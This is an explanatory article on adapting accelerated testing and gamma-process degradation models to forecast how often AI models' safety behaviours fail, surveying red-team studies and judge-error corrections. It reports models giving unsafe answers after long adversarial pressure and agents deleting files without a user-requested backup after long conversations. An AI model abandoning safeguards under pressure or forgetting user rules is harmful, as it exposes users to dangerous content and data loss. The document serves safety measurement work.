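# Estimating long-run failure rates of AI safety behaviours from accelerated red-team tests with gamma-process degradation models

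## Accelerated tests, degradation models and the safety behaviour of AI models

An accelerated test exposes a product to harsher conditions than ordinary use, so that failures that would otherwise take years appear within weeks or months. Reliability engineers fit a statistical model to the results and extrapolate back to ordinary conditions. When the product wears gradually, they often model the damage as a gamma process, a random process that never decreases. Developers of AI models have a similar forecasting problem with safety behaviours, such as refusing to explain how to make a poison gas or asking before deleting a user's files. A developer can spend a few days before release trying hard to make the model fail, and would like to use the results to predict how often it will fail over the following months. Whether the engineers' method can make this prediction depends largely on whether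 anything in a language model wears out.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) puts typical evaluation sets at hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models receive billions a day. Suppose one ordinary query in 100,000 leads to a failure, meaning that the safety behaviour is absent. A test of 1,000 such queries has a 99% chance of finding no failures, and a test of 10,000 still has a 90% chance. A service that handles a billion queries a day would produce about 10,000 failures daily.

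### Years of use in months of testing

Makers of durable hardware have had to estimate long-run failure rates from short tests for decades. *A Review of Accelerated Test Models* (Escobar and Meeker, 2006) gives the example of a communications satellite whose builders may have eight months to test components that must work for 10 or 15 years. Almost nothing would fail in eight months under normal conditions, so engineers raise the temperature, voltage or pressure, or use the product more often. For example, a washing-machine bearing with a median life of 12 years at 8 loads a week would have a median life of roughly 10 months at 112 loads a week, provided that it survives the same number of loads at either rate.

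A crack in a metal part shows how the pieces of such a test fit together. Each time a load bends the part, the crack lengthens a little. Its length is the degradation measure, a number that engineers track over use and that moves towards failure. They also fix a failure threshold, a length at which they will count the part as failed even though it has not yet broken. Clark, Min and colleagues (2025), in *What Quality Engineers Need to Know about Degradation Models*, call this a "soft" failure and compare it to a tyre whose tread has worn below the safe depth. If D(t) is the crack length after t load cycles and D₀ is the threshold, the failure time is

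T = min{t : D(t) ≥ D₀},

the first moment at which the crack is long enough. Statisticians call it the first-passage time. The "time" need not come from a clock: for a crack it can be load cycles, for a tyre it can be miles.

The stress in this example is a load heavier than the part will carry in service. Suppose the crack needs a million cycles to reach the threshold under the ordinary load and 50,000 under the heavy one. The acceleration factor is then 20, and in the simplest model, multiplying any part's lifetime under the heavy load by 20 gives its lifetime in ordinary use. Engineers don't know the ordinary lifetime in advance, so they have to test at several levels of stress, fit a formula that relates stress to the speed of degradation (the link function), and extrapolate it to ordinary conditions. Clark and colleagues describe such a test on Device B, an amplifier chip designed to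 run at 80°C. The testers ran it at 150, 195 and 237°C for about six months, and counted a chip as failed once its output power had dropped by half a decibel. The prediction for 80°C therefore depends on extrapolating the formula to 70 degrees below the coolest test.

The hazard is the chance that a unit fails at the next step, given that it has not failed so far. A cracked part has a rising hazard because the crack grows with each step. Other products have a flat hazard, and the US National Research Council notes in *Reliability Growth Through Testing* (2015) that replacing such units as a precaution is pointless, since an old one is as reliable as a new one. How far ahead a short test can predict also depends on how the hazard changes over time. With a flat hazard of 1% per step, 37% of units survive 100 steps. If the true hazard starts at 1% and climbs, an engineer who assumes it is flat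 will overestimate the product's life, and the error grows with the length of the forecast.

### Counting failures and measuring damage

Accelerated tests differ in what the tester records. In the simplest kind, which Escobar and Meeker call a binary test, the tester records only whether each unit failed. In a life test, the tester also records the time of each failure. In a degradation test, the tester measures the damage, either repeatedly on the same unit or, if measuring destroys the unit, once on each of many units.

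Measuring damage gives the tester information even when nothing fails. If the cracks in twenty parts have all grown to a third of the failure threshold, that growth can help estimate when the parts will fail. *Gamma Process Degradation Modeling and Performance-Driven Opportunistic Maintenance Optimization* (2026) examines LED lighting components that last more than 60,000 hours, or nearly seven years of continuous light. Because field failures are scarce on that timescale, the study uses degradation data from heated tests and models wear as a gamma process.

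To use this extra information, the tester has to show that the measured quantity leads to the failure, and the National Research Council stresses that choosing the right indicator is critical. Clark and colleagues point out that different failure thresholds on the same degradation paths can give very different distributions of failure times. Some systems fail suddenly, with no visible decline beforehand, and for those the tester can only count failures.

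In most safety tests of AI models, a grader marks each reply safe or unsafe, and the result is a count. Turning such a test into a degradation test would require a quantity that changes before the model gives its first unsafe reply.

### How language models produce, and lose, a safety behaviour

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that takes text and computes a probability for every possible next word or word fragment. The numbers that govern this computation are called weights. Training sets them, and they normally stay the same from query to query until the developer releases a new version. To write a reply, the software usually draws a word or fragment at random according to the probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats.

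Because of this sampling, the same query can get a refusal one time and a harmful answer the next. Jones and colleagues define a query's elicitation probability as the chance that a single sampled reply shows the unwanted behaviour. They found many queries with a small but nonzero elicitation probability, including attempted jailbreaks (requests designed to get round a refusal) that seemed not to work at all. Although each reply either shows the behaviour or does not, the elicitation probability is continuous, and a tester can estimate it by repeating the query many times.

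The context also changes. With each new message, the software gives the model the exchange so far, so the text it works from grows. A session is one conversation or one run of an agent, a model that works through a task by calling software tools. The context is short at the start of a session and may be very long by the end.

Developers add safety behaviours through further training. OpenAI reports in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that since early 2023 it has trained its models not to give instructions for self-harm, and that it trains ChatGPT to direct people who express suicidal intent to professional help. Such training shifts the probabilities of a model's replies, making a refusal likely, sometimes extremely likely, but not certain.

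In a red-team test, people or programs try to make the model fail. They disguise a request, press it over many turns, or plant instructions in a document that an agent will read. These methods could naturally serve as the heavier load in an accelerated test. However, Escobar and Meeker separate tests that predict life in ordinary use from tests that look for weaknesses under extreme conditions, and they consider it "very risky" to predict normal use from the second kind. Much red-teaming is of that second kind. Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, observes that adaptive attacks on a few hand-picked prompts are good at finding vulnerabilities but give no statistically interpretable failure frequency. A developer's existing collection of successful attacks is therefore a poor basis for a forecast.

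### What could wear when the weights are fixed

The comparison with metal is limited because answering a query does not change a model's weights, whereas each load on a metal part lengthens the crack. If every query came in a fresh session and from an unchanging population of users, the hazard would be constant and there would be no degradation for a gamma process to model.

"Degradation" could refer to any of three changes. The context grows within a session, and the safety behaviour may weaken as it does. The number of uses grows, which makes it more likely that a rare failure has happened at least once. Finally, the model or its users change, as developers ship new versions and people find new ways of asking.

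Computer scientists have already faced a version of this puzzle. Running software ages even though its code stays fixed. The longer a process runs, the slower it gets and the more often it tends to fail. Trivedi (2021) notes in lecture slides the common belief that software, unlike hardware, does not age. *Accelerated degradation tests applied to software aging experiments* (Matias, Barbetta and colleagues, 2010) names the exhaustion of operating-system resources as a main effect, and uses accelerated degradation tests because failures took so long to appear. Leftover state builds up as the software runs, and a restart clears it. For an AI model, a long context is much the same kind of state, and opening a new session clears it.

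There is direct evidence that a growing context can weaken a model's safety behaviour, much as a growing crack weakens a component. In *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, Salmani and Lewis (2026) tested three open-weight models on two harmful requests, one medical and one about weapons. A second copy of the same model played a persistent adversary, and an automatic classifier judged every reply. Between 85% and 100% of first replies were safe, depending on the model and the request. The range fell to 38–61% by the sixth reply and 15–44% by the fifty-first, although the weights stayed the same. The experiment was small, with two requests and one automatic judge, and these are rates under stress, since few ordinary users push for something dangerous fifty times. But OpenAI has described a similar effect in ChatGPT, writing that in long exchanges "parts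 of the model's safety training may degrade". It said that ChatGPT may correctly name a suicide hotline when a user first mentions intent, but after many messages may give an answer that goes against its safeguards.

Evidence from outside safety is more mixed. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026), a study of agents on long tasks, reports that accuracy per step fell from 0.58 in the first third of a run to 0.44 in the last third, which means the hazard rose. Li, Krishnan and Padman (2025), in *Time-To-Inconsistency*, followed nine models through 36,951 turns in which a simulated user pressed them to abandon a correct answer. A sharp change from one prompt to the next raised the hazard, while accumulated change over the conversation lowered it. Li and colleagues take the second result as a sign of adaptation, but the more fragile conversations could also have already failed and dropped out. Because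 longer sessions don't always weaken a model, the direction of the effect has to be checked for each behaviour.

Some agents also keep notes from one session to the next, so a new session only partly resets them. Zhu, Ro and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agents Are Aging Too*, tested such agents over 50 to 200 sessions and found that their answers from memory generally became less accurate, even with frozen weights. They separate ageing through accumulation, as when repeated summarising drops details or similar entries crowd out the right one, from ageing through events, as when a stored fact changes or the operator swaps the underlying model. Accumulation resembles crack growth, but a model swap is a sudden change that a smooth degradation curve would describe badly. Zhu and colleagues measured recall, so it is still unknown whether refusals decline in the same way.

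The growing number of uses needs no wear at all. If query i has elicitation probability pᵢ, the chance of at least one failure in n queries, drawing one reply to each, is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ).

If every pᵢ is one in 100,000, the probability of at least one failure reaches 63% after 100,000 queries, even though the last query is no riskier than the first. Someone who plots only the cumulative number of failures may mistake its growth for ageing.

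Updates can make an AI model's behaviour safer or less safe, but a gamma process assumes that damage never decreases. OpenAI reports in *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) that updates improved safe responses in its tests of long conversations by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others. The same updates introduced brief safety notes that carry over from earlier conversations in rare high-risk cases, so one user's sessions are no longer always independent of each other. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, suggest treating retraining or a new policy as a repair, after which test results from the old version may no longer be valid. If a developer updates a model every few weeks, this rule restarts its service life each time, so the model never accumulates the years of service that a forecast for an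 amplifier chip covers.

### How far the two fields have met

Accelerated tests and degradation models have hardly been applied to the safety behaviour of AI models. Pan and colleagues, who are reliability engineers, go through their field's methods one by one and explain what each would mean for AI. Stress would mean altered queries or hostile content planted where an agent will find it, and exposure would be measured in miles, task-hours or tool calls. Their worked cases, though, are self-driving cars, an image classifier and simulated perception faults. They lack the data for language-model agents, because incident reports describe failures without recording how much the system was used, so failure rates can't be calculated from them.

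Broadwater's accelerated prompt stress testing is the closest adaptation of engineers' accelerated tests to language models. It samples the same prompts repeatedly, and its main stress is temperature, which controls how freely the model departs from the most likely words. In a calibration run on one small model, failures (which included incoherent replies) rose from about 5.5% at temperature 0 to 7.6% at temperature 1, an acceleration factor of about 1.4, compared with 14 in the washing-machine test. In the main comparison of four models, temperature barely changed the failure rate of three, and the failure rate of the fourth fell from about 8% to 3% as temperature increased. Broadwater explicitly assumes no wear and treats each reply as an independent trial, so the method uses the engineering concepts of stress and acceleration but does not model degradation.

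Li and colleagues use hazards and acceleration factors for conversations, but the failure they study is giving up a correct answer. As of December 2026, no published study appears to fit a gamma process to a language model's safety failures. The same appears true of its two usual alternatives, the Wiener process, which can fall as well as rise, and the inverse Gaussian process, which only rises. The case for using any of these models rests on analogy with hardware and on declines like the one Salmani and Lewis measured, to which nobody has yet fitted such a model.

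## Defining the failure, the unit of use and the quantity to track

Before fitting a degradation model, a tester has to decide what counts as a failure, what unit of use to count failures over, and which quantity to track as a measure of degradation. Any of these decisions can change the forecast severalfold for the same AI model.

### What counts as a failure

If a model responds to a harmful request by changing the subject without refusing, the reply fails under Broadwater's rubric, which requires an explicit refusal of harmful requests. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), an audit of automated safety judges, grades replies from 1 (explicit refusal) to 5 (full compliance) and counts scores of 3 or more as harmful. An evasive reply that doesn't comply scores 2, so it passes.

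The narrowest failure criterion counts only harmful content. A wider one adds every reply that fails to refuse, and the widest also adds defective answers such as gibberish. In Broadwater's study, counting non-refusals as well as harmful content raised one model's failures from 5,361 to 19,504 per 100,000 replies. The narrowest criterion best suits a forecast of harm, though it measures compliance rather than injury. For example, the labellers for *A Coin Flip for Safety* could mark malicious code as harmful even if it would never run. The tester has to apply the same criterion to stressed and ordinary replies, or the change of definition will account for part of the acceleration factor.

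### When the judge makes more errors than the model

Testers can't read a million replies, so they usually have a second language model judge them. Suppose the true failure rate is 1 in 10,000, and the judge catches every failure but also flags 1 safe reply in 1,000. A million replies then contain about 100 failures, and the judge flags those along with about 1,000 safe replies. About ten of every eleven flags are false alarms, and the flagged rate is about eleven times the true failure rate.

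False alarms also distort the estimated acceleration factor. If stress raises the true failure rate from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100, the true factor is 100. But the same judge would flag about 0.11% of the ordinary replies and 1.1% of the stressed ones, so the estimated factor would be only about 10.

The standard correction is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) applies to language-model judges. Let f be the share of replies that the judge flags, s its sensitivity (the share of real failures it flags) and c its specificity (the share of safe replies it passes). Then

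true rate = (f + c − 1) / (s + c − 1).

With f = 0.0011, s = 1 and c = 0.999, this gives back 1 in 10,000. But the numerator is the difference between two nearly equal numbers, so if the judge really flags 1.1 safe replies in 1,000 and the tester assumes 1.0, the estimate doubles. To know the false-positive rate to within about 10%, people would have to check roughly 100,000 safe replies, enough to find 100 false alarms.

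*Noisy but Valid* (2026) uses a small human-labelled set to estimate the judge's error rates, then adjusts the pass mark to allow for them. For a target of 1 failure in 10,000, the adjusted pass mark with this judge would be about 1.1 flags per 1,000 replies. A model that never failed would get 1.0, and a small labelled set can't pin down the judge's error rates precisely enough to distinguish the two.

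Having people read only the flagged replies, about 1,100 in every million, takes far less work. This removes the false alarms but doesn't find the failures that the judge missed. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of judges for agents that handle transactions, found that one judge had a sensitivity of roughly 0.18–0.22 and flagged nothing on part of the data. No formula can recover the true failure rate from zero flags, so people also have to read some of the replies that the judge passed.

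A stress test produces many real failures for measuring a judge's sensitivity, but the measured sensitivity may not hold for ordinary replies. For *A Coin Flip for Safety*, people relabelled 6,642 replies to attacks, all of which an automated judge had flagged. By the study's counts, they found 1,437 harmful and 5,205 harmless, though the percentages printed beside those counts are swapped. Four other judges did only slightly better than chance on average. The sample was hard because it left out the many plain refusals that any judge would pass. Still, the judges' accuracy varied with the attack, the model and the subject, so a tester should check the judge on stressed and ordinary replies separately.

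The judge's errors may also change during a session. Salmani and Lewis had no human check on their automated judge, and they acknowledge that an increasingly hostile conversation may influence its verdicts. If the judge grew stricter during the conversation, the results would look like wear in the tested model.

### From a rate per turn to a rate per month

A turn depends on the conversation before it, and an agent's step also depends on what earlier steps did to the outside world. A new session clears the context but doesn't restore files the agent deleted. A calendar month combines many sessions, and the developer may replace the model partway through.

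The word "turn" needs a definition because a failure rate per message would be about half the rate per reply. Salmani and Lewis number the user's messages and the model's replies in one sequence, so a conversation of depth 101 contains 51 replies.

*A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) uses the task as its unit. Each task is carried out in a fresh session and may need several related prompts. The paper defines reliability as the probability that the next n tasks, drawn from the mix that users actually submit, all succeed. Its calculation treats tasks as independent, so it uses tasks rather than prompts, which depend on each other within a conversation, and excludes agents and long contexts in which one task affects the next.

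The formula for at least one failure in many queries also leads from turns to sessions, with the hazard hₖ at turn k in place of each query's elicitation probability. A session of m turns contains at least one failure with probability

s = 1 − (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂)…(1 − hₘ).

If the hazard is 1 in 10,000 at every turn and a session has 20 turns, s is about 0.2%. Someone who has 30 such sessions a month has a 5.8% chance, given by 1 − (1 − s)³⁰, of meeting at least one failure. A service that runs a million such sessions should expect a failure in about 2,000 of them.

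The 5.8% assumes that the user's sessions are independent. The session formula doesn't need this assumption if the tester has true hazards, but often the tester has only an average failure rate per turn. If that rate is 1 in 10,000, a million 20-turn sessions would contain about 2,000 failed replies on average, however they are spread. If each affected session contains four failed replies, only 500 sessions, or 0.05%, are affected.

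Failures seem to cluster within conversations. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a benchmark of undesirable chatbot behaviour, used a language model to play the user and continue conversations past the opening turn. A violation in the opening turn predicted later ones. Users who continue can also see their first violation in a later turn, so the opening-turn rate is a lower bound on their risk. A forecast should therefore give both the number of failed replies and the number of sessions affected.

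Salmani and Lewis kept each conversation going after its first unsafe reply, so their rate at a given depth includes conversations that had already failed and is not a hazard either. Using those rates in the session formula would count the same failure repeatedly. They recommend that future evaluations also record the time to the first unsafe reply, which a tester could use to estimate the hazard.

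### Memories that survive a new session

Like the agents that keep notes between sessions, many chat assistants save facts about a user and add them to the context of every later conversation. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models with such memories already in their context. In one set of 200 test cases, a model failed if irrelevant memories distorted its answer, for example if it included details of the user's schooling in medical advice. In another set of 200, it failed if it shifted an objective answer towards beliefs recorded in the memories. The median failure rate was 53% for the first set and 97% for the second.

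These rates were measured under stress, because Pulipaka and colleagues searched for combinations of memories and queries that made models fail. But the memories themselves caused much of the effect. Swapping them at random between cases cut failures of the first kind by a factor of 2 to 12, and switching them off substantially reduced the second kind. Neither kind of failure is a lapsed refusal. Each case also had a fixed set of memories, so the results don't show whether the risk grows from one session to the next. If it does, the wear accumulates in the user's account, and a test that opens a new account for every session will miss it.

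*PersistBench* also uses an unusual unit, the case, which counts as failed if any of its three replies fails. If a model fails 53% of cases, its failure rate per reply could be anywhere from 22%, if every case is equally risky, to 53%, if some cases always fail and the others never do.

### A measure that moves before the failure

A yes/no record of refusals gives no degradation path to extrapolate, because a session with ten refusals looks the same whether an eleventh refusal is nearly certain or only 50% likely.

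The tester can tell these apart by estimating the refusal probability. To do this, the tester pauses the session, copies its context many times, puts the test request to each copy and counts the refusals. The original session then continues, unaffected by the measurement. Engineers often can't measure a unit without altering it. Clark and colleagues, for example, describe an adhesive whose strength testers can measure only by pulling the bond apart.

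Fifty sessions with 20 pauses each and 50 copies per pause require 50,000 replies, and a person or a program has to judge each one. Broadwater found that estimates settled after about 20 to 50 samples per prompt, but failure rates in that study were mostly several per cent. With a failure probability of 1 in 10,000, a sample of 50 will contain no failures 99.5% of the time. The method therefore works only where failures are fairly common, which in practice means under stress.

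Salmani and Lewis get a continuous measure more easily, by taking the share of safe replies at each depth across 2,500 conversations per model and request. But that share describes the group, and it would still decline smoothly even if every conversation switched abruptly from always refusing to always complying, each at a different turn. To fit a gamma process to individual conversations, a tester needs repeated measurements within each one.

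Early wear is hard to see in the failure probability p, because a rise from 0.1% to 1% barely shows on a scale from 0 to 100%. The log-odds of failure, ln(p/(1 − p)), rises by 2.3 over that range, as much as it does between 50% and 91%. It also suits a gamma process better because it has no upper limit, whereas a probability can't exceed 1. However, the log-odds estimated from a sample with no failures is minus infinity, so using it requires larger samples or a statistical adjustment.

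Neither scale has a natural failure threshold. An operator who can tolerate one failure in 100 attempts might set the threshold at p = 1%, or −4.6 in log-odds. Crossing it is only a soft failure, and the first harmful reply may come before or after the crossing.

A graded safety score needs only one judgement per reply, and its failure threshold can be defined in words, for example as "partial compliance" at level 3. But a step from level 1 to 2 may not represent the same damage as a step from 4 to 5, and averaging can hide the worst reply. Four explicit refusals and one full compliance average 1.8, so they appear safer than five harmless evasions, which average 2.0.

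For a stated rule, such as asking before deleting files, a program can often check the agent's log without a judge. The tester could track the share of the last 20 deletions for which the agent asked first. This takes little effort, but the only threshold that fits the rule is a single breach. An agent that asked 19 times out of 20 has already failed, so the measure is effectively a count of breaches.

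### Making the measure rise

A gamma process never falls, but a failure probability can, for example when the user changes the subject. The simplest fix is to track the running maximum, the highest value so far. If the failure probability at five pauses is 2%, 5%, 3%, 8% and 4%, the running maximum is 2%, 5%, 5%, 8% and 8%. Singpurwalla (2006), in *On competing risk and degradation processes*, uses the same method for markers that can fall, noting that "cracks do heal". The running maximum first reaches any threshold at the same moment as the original measure, so the first-passage time doesn't change.

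The running maximum hides the recovery. In the example, someone using it to forecast the next reply would put the risk at 8%, twice the latest estimate. It also makes noise look like wear. If the true failure probability stays at 5% and the tester estimates it from 50 copies at each of 20 pauses, the running maximum will average about 11% by the last pause.

If the dips are only measurement error, the tester can model that error instead. *Parametric inference in a perturbed gamma degradation process* (2010) treats the observed path as wear that only increases, plus random noise. Leadbetter, González Caceres and Phatak (2024) use a similar model in *Bayesian Hierarchical Modelling of Noisy Gamma Processes*, but found that they couldn't separate measurement error from real irregularity in the wear with only a few noisy readings. Extra information about either one solves the problem. A tester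 who samples a model repeatedly has information about the measurement error, because the number of samples determines how large the sampling error should be.

If the dips are real, the tester also has to choose which crossing of the threshold counts as the failure. *Passage times of perturbed subordinators with application to reliability* (2012) defines failure as the last crossing, after which the path stays above the threshold. For most safety behaviours the first crossing is the better choice, because a later recovery doesn't undo a harmful answer.

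Singpurwalla also describes a quantity that can't fall, the cumulative hazard. For a session, it is the sum of −ln(1 − hₖ) over the turns so far. A unit fails when this sum reaches a threshold drawn from an exponential distribution with mean 1, so the tester doesn't have to choose a threshold. A gamma process could model the path of the sum, but estimating it requires an estimate of the hazard at every turn, which takes many samples. The sum also rises when the behaviour isn't degrading, since even a constant hazard of 1% adds about 0.01 per turn.

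## Checking whether safety behaviour weakens with use

After choosing a failure criterion and a measure, a tester must check whether the measure gets worse with use. If it does, the shape of the decline matters as much as its size. A model whose rate of safe replies halves in the first few exchanges may give almost none after fifty if the decline continues at that pace, or may still be near half its starting rate if the decline levels off.

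### A fast decline that slows down

Salmani and Lewis ran both short and long conversations, so a tester can check how well the short ones predict the long ones. In the short ones, the model wrote two alternative replies at every turn and the simulated user wrote two follow-ups to each, until every branch held six model replies. This produced 2,048 conversations from each of ten random seeds. The number of branches doubles with every message, so for the long conversations they followed single paths, each with 51 model replies.

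Suppose a tester had only the short conversations. GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, answered the medical request safely 90% of the time in its first reply and 46% in its sixth. The simplest extrapolation assumes that safe replies become rarer by the same proportion each time, here about 13% per reply. The 51st reply is ten times as far from the first as the sixth is, so the predicted rate is

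0.90 × (0.46/0.90)¹⁰ ≈ 0.001.

The observed rate was 0.28. The same extrapolation fails for every model and request in the experiment:

| Model and request | Safe at 1st reply | Safe at 6th | Predicted at 51st | Observed at 51st |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, medical | 0.90 | 0.46 | 0.001 | 0.28 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, weapons | 1.00 | 0.55 | 0.003 | 0.38 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, medical | 1.00 | 0.43 | 0.0002 | 0.22 |
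| Llama-3.2-3B, weapons | 1.00 | 0.61 | 0.007 | 0.44 |
| Gemma-4-26B, medical | 0.85 | 0.38 | 0.0003 | 0.15 |
| Gemma-4-26B, weapons | 1.00 | 0.52 | 0.001 | 0.36 |

The slowdown remains when failure is measured in log-odds. For GPT-OSS-20B on the medical request, the log-odds of failure rise by 2.4 between the first and sixth replies and by only 0.8 over the next 45. A gamma process can fit this curve only if its time-scale function is concave, so that a late reply counts as less use than an early one. The tester has to run long conversations to estimate how much less.

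The slowdown may not occur in any single conversation. If 28% of the conversations never weakened, and safe replies in the rest became 22% rarer with each reply, the overall rates would also be 90%, 46% and 28%. A real mixture would have to be less simple, because Salmani and Lewis report that safety kept declining late in the conversations. The difference matters for a forecast because any long session is risky if all conversations weaken alike, but if they are mixed, a session that has stayed safe for thirty replies is probably one of the more resistant ones.

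The branching conversations could help decide between these explanations because they contain two replies to each context. If every context had a 46% chance of a safe sixth reply, both replies would be safe about 21% of the time. If instead 46% of contexts always led to safe replies and the rest always to unsafe ones, both would be safe 46% of the time. Salmani and Lewis published only averages, so nobody else can make this comparison yet.

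A survival curve would show the share of conversations with no failure so far. The rates give only an upper limit on that share, because conversations continued after an unsafe reply, so one that is safe at its latest reply may have failed earlier. At most 46% of the GPT-OSS-20B conversations got through six replies without a failure, which implies a hazard of at least 12% per reply if the hazard is constant.

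The cause of the decline is also unclear. The simulated user's messages became milder as the conversations went on. After about the fifteenth to twentieth reply, the classifier marked roughly half or more of the user's messages as safe, while the model's replies kept getting worse. Salmani and Lewis suggest that the conversation's history, including the model's earlier concessions, matters as well as the latest message. But a message as mild as "go on" can still serve a harmful goal. And because every long conversation was also hostile, the experiment can't separate the effects of length and pressure.

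### Rules forgotten in harmless conversation

To separate the two, a tester can fill the session with harmless talk. Shen, Zhang and colleagues did this in *A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents* (2026), with agents working for well-meaning users. In one scenario, the user asks the agent to back up a data file before deleting it. The conversation then moves on to the literature of Kyoto and to Bauhaus architecture. After 84 messages, the user asks the agent to resume the earlier task and delete the file. The user repeats the backup instruction in one version and omits it in the other. A program checks the agent's actions to see whether it backed up the file before deleting it.

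Shen and colleagues built 103 scenarios of this kind, covering email, finance, files and three other areas. They ran each one with a short and a long history, with and without the user repeating the rule, five times per model. GPT-5.5 completed the task unsafely in 12.4% of runs when the history was long and the user did not repeat the rule, and in 1.0% of runs in each of the other three conditions.

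The study's strict failure rate counts matched pairs of runs with a long history in which the agent was safe when the user repeated the rule and unsafe when the user didn't. The rate was 11.5% for GPT-5.5 and ranged from 6.8% to 27.8% across seven models. Qwen3.5-4B, a small model, had the highest rate.

This is better evidence of weakening for a forecast of ordinary use than the hostile conversations provide. A forecaster would still have to estimate how often real users state a rule, change the subject and return to the task without repeating the rule. The results also don't give a degradation curve, because the experiment compared only two history lengths. The long histories contained about 6,000 tokens (words or word fragments). The unsafe rate might rise steadily up to that length, jump at some shorter length, or level off well before 6,000 tokens. Each pattern would imply a different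 rate at 60,000 tokens.

### When failure is eventually certain

Shen and colleagues also prove a theorem about an agent that keeps getting opportunities to break its rule. Let hₖ be the hazard at opportunity k, given everything that has happened so far without a violation, and suppose that hₖ is never below some number εₖ. The chance of getting through n opportunities without a failure is then at most

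(1 − ε₁)(1 − ε₂)…(1 − εₙ) ≤ exp(−(ε₁ + ε₂ + … + εₙ)).

If the sum of the lower bounds grows without limit, the right-hand side shrinks to zero, so the agent is certain to fail eventually. The proof doesn't require the agent's successive actions to be independent.

A constant hazard of 1% meets the condition, because the sum increases by 0.01 at every opportunity. After 1,000 opportunities, the agent has only a 0.004% chance of a clean record. But a hazard can stay above zero and still not meet the condition. Shen and colleagues give the example of a hazard that starts at 50% and halves at each opportunity, so that the hazards add up to only 1. The agent has a 30% chance of surviving the first five opportunities and a 29% chance of never failing, so almost all the risk comes in the first five.

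Even when failure is certain, it may be a long way off. If the hazard at the kth opportunity is 10% divided by k, it is 10% at the first opportunity, 5% at the second and 3.3% at the third. The sum of these hazards grows without limit, but so slowly that the agent would still have about a 24% chance of no failures after a million opportunities. A developer therefore can't use the theorem to predict how many failures to expect next month. No finite test can establish that the theorem's condition holds either, because hazards that looked steady throughout the test could later fall fast enough to keep the sum finite. Shen and colleagues note that the conclusion need not hold if someone resets the context or reinforces the rule.

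The experiment gives each agent one opportunity per run, so it doesn't show how the hazard changes from one opportunity to the next. If the hazard were 12.4% at every opportunity after a long history, the probability of at least one failure in ten opportunities would be 73%. If instead the agent always failed in 12.4% of scenarios and never in the others, the probability would still be 12.4% after ten opportunities in the same scenario.

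The confidence interval for the strict failure rate suggests that failures were concentrated in particular scenarios. For GPT-5.5, the interval is 10.7 percentage points wide, from 6.4% to 17.1%. It would have been about 5.5 points wide if all 515 pairs of runs had been independent, and about 12.3 points wide if the five repetitions of each scenario had always agreed. The repetitions must therefore have agreed most of the time, so multiplying the average rate over many similar tasks would exaggerate the risk.

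### Drift that starts early and then stops

Repeated measurements within a session would show the shape of a decline directly. Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) made such measurements in *CONTEXTECHO*, though of a model's persona rather than its safety. They copied the context from various points in recorded coding sessions and added an unrelated question to each copy, such as what the model's favourite programming language is. In a fresh chat, a model may reply that it has no preferences, but deep into a long coding session it may answer "Python".

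An automatic judge scored each answer from 0 (drifted) to 3 (fully in the assistant's usual manner). The drift gap is the difference between the score after meaningless filler of the same length and the score after the real session. For four Claude models, made by Anthropic, Ding and colleagues measured the gap at eight points in the first 1,500 steps of one session. Six of those points show the pattern:

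| Model | Step 1 | Step 5 | Step 25 | Step 100 | Step 500 | Step 1,500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5 | 0.68 | 0.44 | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.84 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.76 | 0.60 |
| Haiku 4.5 | 0.24 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.80 |
| Opus 4.1 | 0.08 | −0.08 | −0.08 | −0.24 | 0.12 | −0.12 |

Each figure has a margin of error of roughly 0.2 to 0.5, so the small ups and downs may be noise. The differences in when drift began are larger. Sonnet 4.5 had drifted by the first step, Sonnet 4.6 drifted somewhere between steps 5 and 25, and Opus 4.1 showed no drift in 1,500 steps. A tester who stopped at step 5 would have judged Sonnet 4.6 stable, while one who extended a straight line from step 1 through step 25 would have predicted a gap of 2.7 at step 100, which is nearly the whole scale. The actual gap at step 100 was 0.72.

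Ding and colleagues then followed a newer model, Sonnet 5, through 57 sessions. The gap was already present a tenth of the way through and became slightly smaller towards the end. Most of these measurements used a fixed window of context, but a repeat with the full context also showed no clear change from beginning to end. Drift remained when the coding software compacted the context by replacing older messages with a summary.

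The size of the drift is much less certain than its timing. The main judge's scores showed an average gap of 0.17 points in those 57 sessions, but the combined scores of five judges put it at 0.04, and the judges' scores differed on its direction. Among models tested in September 2026, Opus 5 had a gap of 1.20 and GPT-6 had almost none. A decline measured on one model is therefore weak evidence about another, even when both come from the same developer.

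Stating a preference for Python harms nobody, and a model could drift in this way while refusing dangerous requests as firmly as ever.

### Time to the first failure

To estimate a hazard, a tester needs to know when each session first failed. Li and colleagues recorded this for models pressured to abandon a correct answer, following each conversation until the first wrong answer or the eighth challenge. A conversation with no wrong answer after all eight challenges is "censored", meaning that its failure time is known only to fall after the end of the test. Survival analysis, the branch of statistics that deals with the time until an event, can use these incomplete records without treating them as permanent successes.

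One of the models that Li and colleagues fitted uses the Weibull distribution, whose hazard at time t is

h(t) = (k/λ)(t/λ)^(k−1),

where λ sets the timescale and k the shape. The hazard falls if k is below 1, stays constant if k equals 1 and rises if k is above 1. The Weibull model gave some of the most accurate predictions, and Li and colleagues describe the risk as accelerating over the conversation. Eight challenges are too few to show whether the acceleration lasts. In Salmani and Lewis's much longer conversations, between two thirds and three quarters of the total decline had happened by the sixth reply.

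Another result in the paper casts doubt on the finding that accumulated change in a conversation lowers the hazard. The quarter of conversations with the most accumulated change have a median survival of 4.2 rounds, compared with 7.8 or more for low-risk conversations. A forecaster shouldn't use accumulated change as a measure of wear until someone has established whether it raises or lowers the hazard.

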